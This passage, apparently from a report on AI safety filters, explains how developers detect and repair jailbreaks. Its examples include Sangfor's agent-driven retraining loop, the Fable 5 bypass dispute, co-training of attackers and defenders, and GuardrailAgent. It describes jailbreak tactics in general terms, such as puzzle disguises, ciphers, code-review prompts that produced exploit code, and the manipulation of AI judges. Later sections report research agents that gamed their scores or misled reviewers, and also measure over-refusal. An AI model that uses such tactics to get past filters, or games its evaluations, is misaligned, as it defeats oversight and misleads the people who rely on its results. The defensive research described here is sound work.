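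The developer of a hosted filter may well be able to make far more attempts than outsiders, because it doesn't ban its own accounts. It can also read the filter's scores, so it should learn more from each attempt. Outsiders can practise on other systems, but this helps them less. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against a different model, only 12% worked, compared with 67% against the original target. There were exceptions, such as attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4, which worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 replays. The developer of a downloadable filter loses most of these advantages once it releases the filter.

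The model's weakest assumption is that both sides try the same kinds of attack. If an outsider thinks of a tactic that the developer's attacker never tries, the developer's million attempts won't expose that weakness. So a developer gains more from adding a different attacker model, or a few inventive people, than from running the same search for longer.

The developer's head start also shrinks as new models come out. In Panfilov and colleagues' formula, an attacker that scores 60% succeeds 8% of the time against a target that scores 80%. An attacker using a newly released downloadable model that also scores 80% would succeed against the same target 31% of the time. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest systems already in use whenever a much stronger downloadable model appears.

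## Repairing a filter after someone gets past it

Even a developer that tests heavily before release will miss some holes, so it needs a way to close them afterwards. Suppose a pupil discovers that the school's chatbot will turn Friday's exam answers into crossword clues. The school then has seven jobs:

1. Notice. A teacher wonders why six pupils are solving the same crossword.
2. Confirm. Staff find the conversation in the logs and check that the trick works on the current filter.
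3. Rate. They work out whether it reveals one answer or the whole key, and how many pupils know about it.
4. Generate examples. A language model writes crosswords that give away exam answers, and harmless ones about biology.
5. Retrain the classifier on both kinds.
6. Check for damage. The new classifier must still stop older tricks and allow ordinary lessons, including ordinary crosswords.
7. Release the new version.

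### Repair from a single example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should put less effort into building filters that withstand every attack and more into blocking each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appears. They tested how few examples a repair needs, using six known attack strategies, including ciphers and many-turn steering, and a variant of each. The variant of a cipher attack, for example, used a different code. The defender saw only successful examples of the original strategies.

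A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The best of five methods was to retrain a guard model on these imitations and harmless messages. After one observed example per strategy, this cut the success rate of the original attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of the variants by a factor of more than 15.

If an attack had worked half the time before the repair, its user would now need about 480 tries on average for one success, or about 30 after switching to the variant. These figures are averages over six strategies and three models, and tries aren't really independent, but the repair clearly protects much better against the attack that prompted it than against a close variant.

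In another method, a language model wrote text patterns to block. After one example, these patterns cut the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold, but they did much worse on the variants, as expected of literal rules. Generating more imitations per example greatly improved the retrained guard model.

Retraining barely raised the share of ordinary messages that the system refused. The test may slightly understate the increase, because the harmless training messages came from the same public collection as the test messages. Peng and colleagues suspect that the guard model partly adapted to that collection.

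The experiment also left out two difficult parts of the job: noticing a new attack, and withstanding an attacker who adapts to the repaired filter. It assumed that the developer could recognise harmful answers after sending them, and the researchers chose the variants in advance.

### Three agents and two human decisions

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that has been running in a commercial product since April 2026. Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, sells a small guard model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its staff used to repair the model by hand, but three AI agents now do most of the repair work.

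Noticing that someone has gotten past a filter still depends heavily on people. Staff learn about new jailbreaks from customers, their own red-teaming, research papers and security forums. They learn about new kinds of harm mainly from customers, such as a bank whose users were getting gambling advice despite the filter.

The company also searches automatically for harms nobody has reported. Software turns each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures its average distance from the ten most similar training examples. It flags the conversation if that distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training examples. Staff review flagged conversations once at least 30 of them form a cluster. Waiting for 30 cases is reasonable for gambling tips, but a developer worried about weapons could not wait that long.

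The first human decision is whether a suspected threat is real. Staff who confirm one write a description of it, state what does and doesn't count, and attach at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours. The agents then take over:

- The generation agent writes about 4,000 examples, half of them harmful. For a new jailbreak, it derives rewriting rules from the staff's examples and applies them to plain requests. It disguises harmless requests too, so that the filter doesn't learn to block a style of writing. For a new harm, it writes harmless messages on the same topic. A request for a betting system might sit beside a question about how banks detect illegal payments.
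- The validation agent checks the labels against the staff's description and returns bad examples for repair. It then runs the current filter eight times on each remaining example. An example counts as hard if the filter gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 80% or less. The agent keeps every hard example and some of the easy ones.
- The routing agent trains a new filter and decides what to do with it.

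The gambling round shows why the easy examples matter. The filter originally deployed had caught only 43% of harmful gambling messages, so most of the hard examples were harmful. The published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. The agent adds a quarter as many easy examples on the side where the filter is weak and half as many on the other side:

1,520 + 380 + 560 + 280 = 2,740

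A filter trained with these examples scored 98.6 on F1, which is high only when a filter catches most harmful messages and raises few false alarms. A filter trained on the hard examples alone scored 90.1 and blocked 8.8% of the harmless test messages, compared with 1.5% for the first filter. Training on all 4,000 examples gave 97.3, so selecting examples mostly saves training time.

### The rule for releasing a repair

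The routing agent doesn't adjust the old filter. It trains a new one from the same starting model on the original data plus the selected examples from every round so far, which helps the filter remember earlier threats. The company can also discard a bad round without leaving any trace of it in the next version. The new filter then has to pass this test:

| F1 on the new threat | Largest loss on any earlier threat | What happens next |
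|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | Any | The generation agent writes new examples |
| 95 or more | 5 points or less | The filter qualifies for release |
| Anything else | | The agent applies reinforcement learning, then tests again |

Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report in detail needed the reinforcement learning. If a threat fails the test twice, a person takes over, which is the second human decision. The paper also mentions a release review, but the repair hours it lists don't include that review.

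The rule compares each version only with the one before it, so losses could add up. If the score on one old threat fell by four points in each of five rounds, every version would pass, but the score would end up 20 points lower. In practice, the score on the first threat fell only from 96.7 to 96.2 over the next five rounds. Between the first version and the last, scores rose on five of six general safety tests and fell by 0.2 points on the other.

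Repairing a filter can also mean blocking fewer harmless messages. In the role-play test, the original filter caught 97% of the attacks but also blocked 67% of the harmless messages. The retrained filter caught about as many attacks and blocked 1.7% of the harmless messages. However, Ming and colleagues don't report how many harmless messages the filter blocks in live traffic, which is what customers would notice.

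### Whether the repairs keep up with the arrivals

Sangfor identified 15 threats that needed a repair between April and June, or about 7.5 a month. Its staff had previously completed three or four repairs a month, at 40 to 90 hours each. If both rates held, the backlog would grow by about four threats a month and reach almost 50 after a year.

A round with the agents takes 16 hours, or 24 if it needs reinforcement learning. The system closed 14 of the 15 threats, and staff took over the other one. People spend about 15 hours a month confirming 7.5 threats, so human work no longer limits the pace.

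Queueing theory gives a rough idea of how much room the system has left. Assume that threats arrive at random, that the system repairs one at a time, and that each repair takes S hours. If the system is busy for a share ρ of the time, a threat waits on average

ρ × S ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

hours before its repair begins. With S at 20 hours and 720 hours in a month, this gives:

| Confirmed threats per month | Share of time busy | Average hours until the repair is ready |
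|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 21% | 23 |
| 15 | 42% | 27 |
| 30 | 83% | 70 |
| 36 | 100% | Keeps growing |

The system could therefore handle twice as many threats with little extra delay, but not five times as many. If AI attackers made new jailbreaks much easier to find, Sangfor would have to run several repairs at once.

The times in the table start when staff begin confirming a threat, but the hole has been open since somebody first used it. If noticing it takes two weeks and repairing it takes another day, each hole is open for 15 days. At 7.5 new holes a month, Little's law gives an average of 7.5 × 15/30, or about 3.8, open at once. An instant repair would only reduce this to 3.5, whereas noticing in one week instead of two would reduce it to 2. Once repairs take a day, a developer with slow detection gains far more from better monitoring than from faster training.

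### The score on a threat before its turn

Ming and colleagues tested every version of the filter on all six threats, including those it had not yet trained on. This makes it possible to see whether the filter improved against a threat before its own round:

| Threat, in order of repair | Original filter | Just before its own round | After its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
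| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Five rounds of repair, covering two other jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harm, raised the filter's score on the mathematical disguise by only about 11 points, to 68.7. A filter that blocked all 413 harmful and 497 harmless messages in the test would score 62, so the filter had learned almost nothing useful about this attack from those rounds. One round on the disguise itself then added 28 points.

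The system therefore caught up with new threats quickly but didn't anticipate them. The early scores probably exaggerate the weakness somewhat, because the company drew its tests from harmful messages the filter had let through and harmless ones it had blocked. But this choice of tests doesn't explain why the sixth threat needed its own round.

The researchers also tested the filter on published versions of the three jailbreak techniques, which the training pipeline hadn't used. The final filter scored 92.4 on the mathematical one. These tests contain only harmful requests, so the filter can't lose points for false alarms, and a score of 92.4 means it caught about 86% of the attacks. The previous version had caught 63%, so the repair also helped against another group's version of the attack.

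The company ran all of these tests itself. The 14 successes in 15 are consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%. The one failure was against an attack in a language that has little training data and that the models generating the examples wrote poorly. An attacker could look for other such languages.

The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, because most of Sangfor's customers use the filter that way. A chatbot with long conversations would also need repairs against attacks that split a request across messages or steer the conversation gradually, and this loop can't yet learn from those. Nobody reports testing the repaired filter with new attacks designed to beat it, as Nasr and colleagues did with published defences, so a score of 97 on earlier attacks is weak evidence that it would withstand an adaptive attacker.

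### The Fable 5 bypass of June 2026

Sangfor's staff could decide for themselves which threats were real and how urgent they were. But when Amazon researchers found a way past the filters on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether the threat was real and how urgent it was.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns about Anthropic's newest models with senior officials that week, according to one unnamed person cited in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). Amazon didn't confirm this, saying only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

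On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig treats the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

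The White House and Anthropic gave different accounts of what led to the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Both accounts could be true, since a company might well refuse to withdraw a model over a finding it considered minor. The Commerce Department's export control bureau didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

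The government may also have had other reasons. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5*, an Italian news report, repeated a claim by the news site Semafor that officials were worried about a Chinese group's possible access to the models. A better filter wouldn't have addressed that concern.

### How serious the bypass was

In its first statement, Anthropic described a method that was essentially asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The company said this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. That is more serious than finding flaws, because Fable 5's filters were supposed to stop exploits from being written.

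The company defended itself mainly by reporting that several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, an attacker could have used other models to get everything the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5.

This argument is strong for the flaws listed in the report but weaker for the technique, because a bypass that works for finding easy flaws in one program might also work for finding hard ones in another. According to Punto Informatico, the researchers reportedly used Fable 5 to find flaws in at least four programs, so the method seems reusable. Anthropic concluded that the bypass hadn't exposed any of the advanced abilities that distinguish Mythos 5. But Anthropic ran this comparison itself while its product was offline,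 and it had a strong reason to want a mild result.

Amazon had a financial incentive not to raise a false alarm. Punto Informatico describes it as Anthropic's main shareholder, and it also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. This is a reason to think its researchers took the finding seriously, though it doesn't show that they were right.

Experts also disagreed about whether this was a jailbreak. The head of the security company Luta Security said it wasn't, and called it a form of prompting for defensive work. What the method unlocked matters more than whether it counts as a jailbreak. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, a non-universal jailbreak works for only one or a few prompts. Amazon's method seems to fall between that and a universal jailbreak, since it worked on several programs but for one kind of task.

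Other people also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic classed every jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor, but it was again judging its own product. Gleave writes that developers tend to dispute how severe outsiders' findings are. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak, but it didn't take place until July, after the repair.

### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers might contain information too vague to help an attacker. It gave no figure for variants of the technique, and the repairs by Peng and colleagues did noticeably worse on variants. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging, on top of the harmless requests that Fable 5's wide safety margin already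 blocked, but didn't say how much more.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That verdict would be notable because the department also oversees export controls, but the public wording is Anthropic's.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Its withdrawal had blocked the bypass, but also every other use of the model. The 19 days are not comparable with Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours, because Anthropic spent much of that time reviewing evidence with the government.

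The incident also changed how Anthropic begins a repair. It opened a programme for researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It had already begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate bypasses. With such records, a developer that learns of a technique can check who else used it in the past month. Users give up some privacy in return, and Anthropic admits that the policy hurts its relationship with customers.

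### Four scores for a bypass

Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale on which to compare their views. The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework is meant to provide one. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of its four scales roughly as follows:

| | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
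| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, which should help the people who write repairs decide what to fix first. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't be rated high just because it is easy to use. The developer should still address a jailbreak that scores 0, but its ordinary policies and security procedures should be enough.

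The order of repairs matters most when the team has a backlog. In Anthropic's earlier draft of a similar scale, each level is several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a critical bypass is 125 times as serious as a low one, three levels down. Leaving the critical one open for a day adds as much exposure as leaving 125 low ones open, so a team should drop almost anything else to fix it. Anthropic promises to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its draft lets reviewers raise a rating above the calculated level, for instance if no quick repair exists, but never lower it.

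On the Forum's scale, the rating of Amazon's bypass would depend almost entirely on the first score, capability gain. If the method was just to ask the model to read some code and fix it, it was easy to use, and it became easy to discover once Anthropic described it publicly. The rating would still be at the bottom if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, because the capability gain would be 0. If the same request could also find flaws that only Fable 5 could find, the rating could be high.

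Rating a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond what is available elsewhere has a drawback. When one developer releases a capable model with weak filters, jailbreaks of every other model get lower ratings, although they are no harder to use than before. This is sensible for deciding which vulnerability to fix today, since fixing one achieves little if the attacker can switch to another model. But if every developer reasons this way, each can call its own vulnerabilities unimportant because the others have the same ones.

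The framework is still a draft, and even an agreed scale wouldn't determine who does the scoring. An outside body such as CAISI could settle most of a dispute like the one in June by running the same requests on Fable 5 and on weaker models, as long as it chose some of the programs itself rather than testing only those in the original report.

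## Letting AI systems design safeguards

In Sangfor's repair system, AI agents write the training examples and retrain the filter, but people designed the whole procedure and confirm each threat. Other researchers have delegated more to AI by training an attacker and a defender against each other, letting agents change a filter while it is in use, or having AI systems invent the method of repair.

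### Training an attacker and a defender together

In co-training, the attacker keeps adapting as the defence improves, whereas a fixed set of training attacks doesn't get harder.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one language model play both roles. Their method trains the model's own refusals, not a separate filter. Each round has four steps:

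1. As attacker, the model receives a plain request and rewrites it. It disguises harmful requests and makes harmless ones look suspicious.
2. As defender, the same model answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A judge model labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both roles.

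The defender's main results are below, assuming each part of the score is worth one point. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's.

| Request | Defender's answer | For a harmless answer | For refusing or answering correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helps | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

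If the attacker sent only harmful requests, the defender could earn full marks by refusing everything. The harmless requests make that strategy costly.

Liu and colleagues also prove that in a simpler game, every answer the defender gives is safe at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In this game, the judge gives each exchange a single score, which is below zero for an unsafe answer and zero for a plain refusal. If the defender gave an unsafe answer to some request, the attacker could send that request every time and hold the defender's average score below zero. Since the attacker can't do better at equilibrium, the average would already have to be at least that low. But then the defender could do better by refusing everything, so the state wouldn't be an equilibrium.

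However, "safe" here only means that the judge scores the answer at zero or above, so the theorem doesn't rule out harm that the judge doesn't recognise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not reach an equilibrium, and they add rewards that the simpler game leaves out.

They then tested the trained models with three outside attack methods. X-Teaming plans a conversation over many turns, PAIR keeps rewording a single message, and AutoDAN searches for an effective prompt by optimisation. The table gives attack success rates before and after training:

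| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88% → 62% | 30% → 15% | 52% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% → 80% | 31% → 19% | 56% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% → 66% | 22% → 11% | 17% → 11% |

Training helped in every case, but attacks through long conversations still succeeded at least 62% of the time. The attacker sent only one message per round in training, so training never exposed the defender to gradual steering.

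Some of the benefit came from training against an attacker that kept adapting. On one collection of disguised harmful requests, the success rate against the 14B model fell from 74% to 51% after training on fixed attacks, and to 37% after co-training. On a collection of well-known jailbreak prompts, the two methods did equally well. Co-training also reduced the repetition that Perez and colleagues had seen in their attacker. An attacker trained against an unchanging defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in co-training, probably because the defender learned to resist whichever tactic the attacker used most.

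### DARWIN and attacks it had not trained on

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop to train a separate filter. The attacker is a language model with a library of strategies. Software collects strategies from public sources, combines and alters them, and discards any that resemble existing ones or succeed less than 80% of the time against a test model. The library grew from 50 strategies to 200. When the filter blocks an attempt, the attacker adds another strategy and gradually learns which combinations work.

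The filter began as a copy of Qwen3Guard and trained for 20 rounds. Each round used 500 examples, 50 of them harmful. Half of all the examples were disguised, and the rest were plain. Another model checked that each disguise hadn't changed the original request, and the disguised example then kept that request's label.

On nine public collections of harmful prompts, the finished filter caught 95.0% on average, compared with 84.7% for the original Qwen3Guard. A filter trained on a fixed set of attacks from the final attacker caught 89.6%. Training against an attacker that responded to the filter but never expanded its library raised this to at most 92.5%. Responding to the filter and expanding the library therefore each seem to add a few percentage points.

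Qi and colleagues also withheld entire families of attacks from training. These attacks got past an early version of the filter 54% of the time and the last version 26% of the time. When the library stayed at 50 strategies, they got past the last version 49% of the time. This is some of the better evidence that a filter can learn to block kinds of attacks it wasn't trained on. In Sangfor's system, by contrast, five rounds of repair had barely prepared the filter for the sixth threat.

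The evidence is limited, though, because the attacks didn't adapt to the filter. And although they were new to this training process, Qwen3Guard's earlier training may have included similar ones.

### Agents that change a filter while it runs

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, describe a filter that learns by storing information instead of retraining. It has three stores:

- past jailbreak prompts;
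- summaries of attack strategies, which a language model extracts from research papers;
- typical answers from models that someone has jailbroken.

An input agent first compares each request with the most similar past jailbreaks. If none is close enough, it checks the request against the strategy summaries. An output agent compares the model's answer with the stored answers. The system updates itself without requiring human approval. It searches the web for new material on a schedule, such as weekly, and when the output agent catches an attack that the input agent missed, it saves the prompt as a candidate for the first store.

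In tests on an old, weakly protected model, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. It also blocked 1.6% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 blocked 0.1%. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, that would be about 160,000 wrong blocks a day instead of 10,000. GuardrailAgent takes about ten seconds to check both the request and the answer, and costs roughly $0.009 per exchange, or $90,000 a day for the same service.

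Chang and colleagues also started the system with empty stores and let it learn only from its own output agent. After about 90 attacks, the input agent's detection rate had risen from 3% to 80%. It quickly learned to stop attacks that reuse a template, but remained much weaker against PAIR and a related method, which write new wording each time. Ming and colleagues point out that such a system can store an attack only after encountering it, and that it generalises poorly to variants.

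An agent could instead write rules. After pupils used crosswords to get exam answers, a language model might propose: "Block any puzzle whose solution is an answer to an exam that pupils have not yet sat." A teacher can read this before it takes effect and see that it would also block word searches but allow ordinary crosswords. It's much harder to read thousands of stored prompts and predict what a filter based on them will block. But written rules also tend to be based on past attacks. Peng and colleagues had a language model write text patterns, which did poorly on variants of known attacks, and Ming and colleagues warn that an attack in a new form may match none of the accumulated rules.

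### AI researchers that invent a repair

GuardrailAgent can change what it stores but not how it works. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) went further with an agent that fine-tunes a model to correct safety failures, including one kind of jailbreak. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI systems choose the training method itself. Their study concerns model behavior rather than filters. Compliance with jailbreaks was one of ten target failures, which also included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs).

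For each failure, the process worked like this:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.
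5. A separate program scored the model and published the result to all five agents, which then tried again for up to 48 hours.

On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The program combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. Scores of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method had to improve the result on every test, or its total score was zero. The program also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

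The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly to simulated conversations of up to five turns. But when agents optimised for a single test, the results didn't generalise, so the success depended partly on people choosing several different tests.

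Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the AI method closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human idea closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The AI score was also the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. That is too small to explain the gap on deception, but the AI's chance to revise might explain much of it.

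Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, but they all had human ideas to work from because they read the same published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one approach from that research.

In the experiment closest to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet had been optimising for that same audit, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar problems. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits this qualification. The qualification matters for filters because a new kind of attack or harm has no test yet.

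### What people still decided

In all four systems, AI took over much of the search for attacks, examples or methods, but people still made other decisions:

| System | Goal | Judge | Test set | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training by Liu and colleagues | People chose the harmful and harmless starting requests | People chose an existing guard model | People chose public tests and outside attacks | Left to people |
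| DARWIN | People chose the labelled starting requests | People wrote the instructions for judge models | People chose public tests and held back some attacks | The researchers published the filter after 20 rounds |
| GuardrailAgent | People chose what kind of material to collect | The output agent decides what the input agent missed | People chose public attacks, and an AI wrote the harmless prompts | Updates take effect automatically |
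| AI researchers | People chose the ten failures | People chose the scoring methods | People chose the tests, including the hidden ones | Left to people |

None of these systems set its own definition of harm. GuardrailAgent came closest to running without people, because it can change a working filter without human direction.

### When the judge or the attacker is too familiar

Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, manipulated AI judges into approving forbidden content in 99% of attempts. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the team as saying that retraining the judges on such weaknesses can reduce this rate to nearly zero.

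A judge that misses some kinds of harm can undermine co-training even if nobody manipulates it. The attacker gets no reward for eliciting those harms, so training doesn't push it to find more of them, and the defender gets no penalty for allowing them. Both could appear to improve while the weakness remains.

One remedy is to score the finished system with a different judge. Liu and colleagues trained a model with Qwen3Guard as the judge, and it also did well when another guard model scored it. Their attack tests used different judges again. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned to score well with one judge, though the judges could still make the same mistakes.

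A defence can also become too closely tuned to the attacker it trained with. Qi and colleagues attacked four models that other teams had trained alongside attackers, allowing up to 60 tries per request. They succeeded on 92% to 100% of the requests, and needed fewer than three tries on average against the weakest model. The best protection is to test with attackers that had no part in training. DARWIN's filter should be tested the same way, against an outside attacker that adapts to it.

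### Filters that miss the same attacks

Developers often add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each filter misses 5% of harmful exchanges. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

5% × 5% = 0.25%

But if the second filter misses half of whatever the first one misses, both miss

5% × 50% = 2.5%

That is ten times as many, although each filter looks exactly as good as before when tested alone.

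GuardrailAgent's results show that a second check may add little. Chang and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks confirmed to have produced harmful answers. The input agent missed 13.7% of them, and the output agent caught only 15.9% of those misses, so 11.5% got past both. If the output agent had been as good as the input agent and made independent mistakes, only 1.9% would have. Shared blind spots don't necessarily explain the whole difference, because the output agent may simply be weak.

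If one model writes the attacks, labels the examples and judges the results in an automated design process, it may overlook the same thing at every step. Ming and colleagues describe a system that uses a separate classifier to find gaps in a filter, but an attack that the classifier also misses never reaches the repair process. Using models from different companies should help somewhat, though they may have learned from similar data, and reports from users provide another source of evidence.

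To check for shared blind spots, a developer should test the second filter on the attacks that the first one missed. The second filter's average performance can't show how many attacks both filters miss.

### Poisoned feedback and growing refusal

Users can deliberately corrupt a filter that learns from their conversations. Suppose pupils who want the school's output filter switched off repeatedly get it to flag conversations that are mostly ordinary biology questions. If the system stores these as jailbreaks, it may start blocking biology lessons, and the teachers might then switch the filter off. An attacker could also try to get harmful examples into a store of harmless ones, so that the filter learns to allow them.

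GuardrailAgent's fast learning could make this kind of poisoning easy. If about 90 examples can teach the filter to stop most of a set of attacks, a few dozen bad examples may teach it something false. Chang and colleagues found that the input agent withstood injected instructions and paraphrased attacks, but those tests targeted its decisions, not its stores. Developers can limit the damage by recording where each example came from and capping how many one account can contribute. They should also test each update on harmless requests and be able to undo it.

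Even honest feedback can make a filter block too much, because most of the examples it collects are attacks. Qi and colleagues measured this by removing harmless examples from DARWIN's training. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the filter let through:

| Training | Harmless requests on sensitive topics | Everyday practical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 80.0% | 98.8% |
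| Without disguised harmless examples | 59.0% | 81.5% |
| Without any harmless examples | 25.0% | 58.2% |

The two weakened versions caught more harmful prompts than the full one. Liu and colleagues report an even more extreme case, in which another training method stopped nearly all harmful answers from one Llama model but cut the share of harmless test questions it would answer from 92.4% to 0.4%. Holding every new version to a firm limit on harmless prompts wrongly blocked would catch this.

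### Mistakes in the goal

An automated process can do exactly what people asked and still produce a bad safeguard. Suppose the school's policy allows pupils to discuss past papers, but a teacher has reused one of last year's questions in Friday's exam. Because the policy allows pupils to discuss that question, the attacker won't look for this leak, the defender won't close it, and the judge will approve the answer. More training won't fix this, because it would only make the filter follow the same policy more reliably.

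Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about a similar problem in AI safety research generally. Some of that research involves questions whose answers are hard to check, so an AI system doing the research could produce convincing work with a serious mistake that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then be confident in an unsafe system, even if no AI system had tried to deceive them.

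Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't work on a failure that nobody has turned into a test. They suggest building AI systems that predict new failures or turn a few reported examples into a test. Either could shorten the time between a first incident and a repair. But someone would still have to check that the new test measures the right thing.

### Which steps to delegate

The best argument for delegation is that a filter's origin doesn't matter if its owner can reliably test whether it stops unseen attacks and spares harmless requests. AI systems can also try far more methods than people can. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an AI researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe human researchers as the bottleneck in this kind of work. Attackers can automate their search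 too, so a developer that does every step by hand may fall behind.

The case for letting AI systems design safeguards is strongest when the task is writing attacks, generating examples or trying out training methods, because later tests can expose most mistakes in those steps. It is much weaker for choosing the goal, checking the judge and selecting the hidden tests, because mistakes there can let a bad filter pass.

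AI agents that do research also have an incentive to exploit weak tests. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, while in others it imitated the format of the test or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that could change its own tests could raise its score more easily.

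Keeping people involved in these steps need not slow a repair much, since Sangfor's staff take about two hours to confirm a threat. A person should also approve each release, because a change can affect every user at once.

In an emergency, the school could let an agent add a narrow rule overnight without prior approval. The rule would expire the next day unless a teacher approved it. The school shouldn't let the agent change the tests or the limit on wrong blocks in the same way, because the teacher needs both to judge the new rule.
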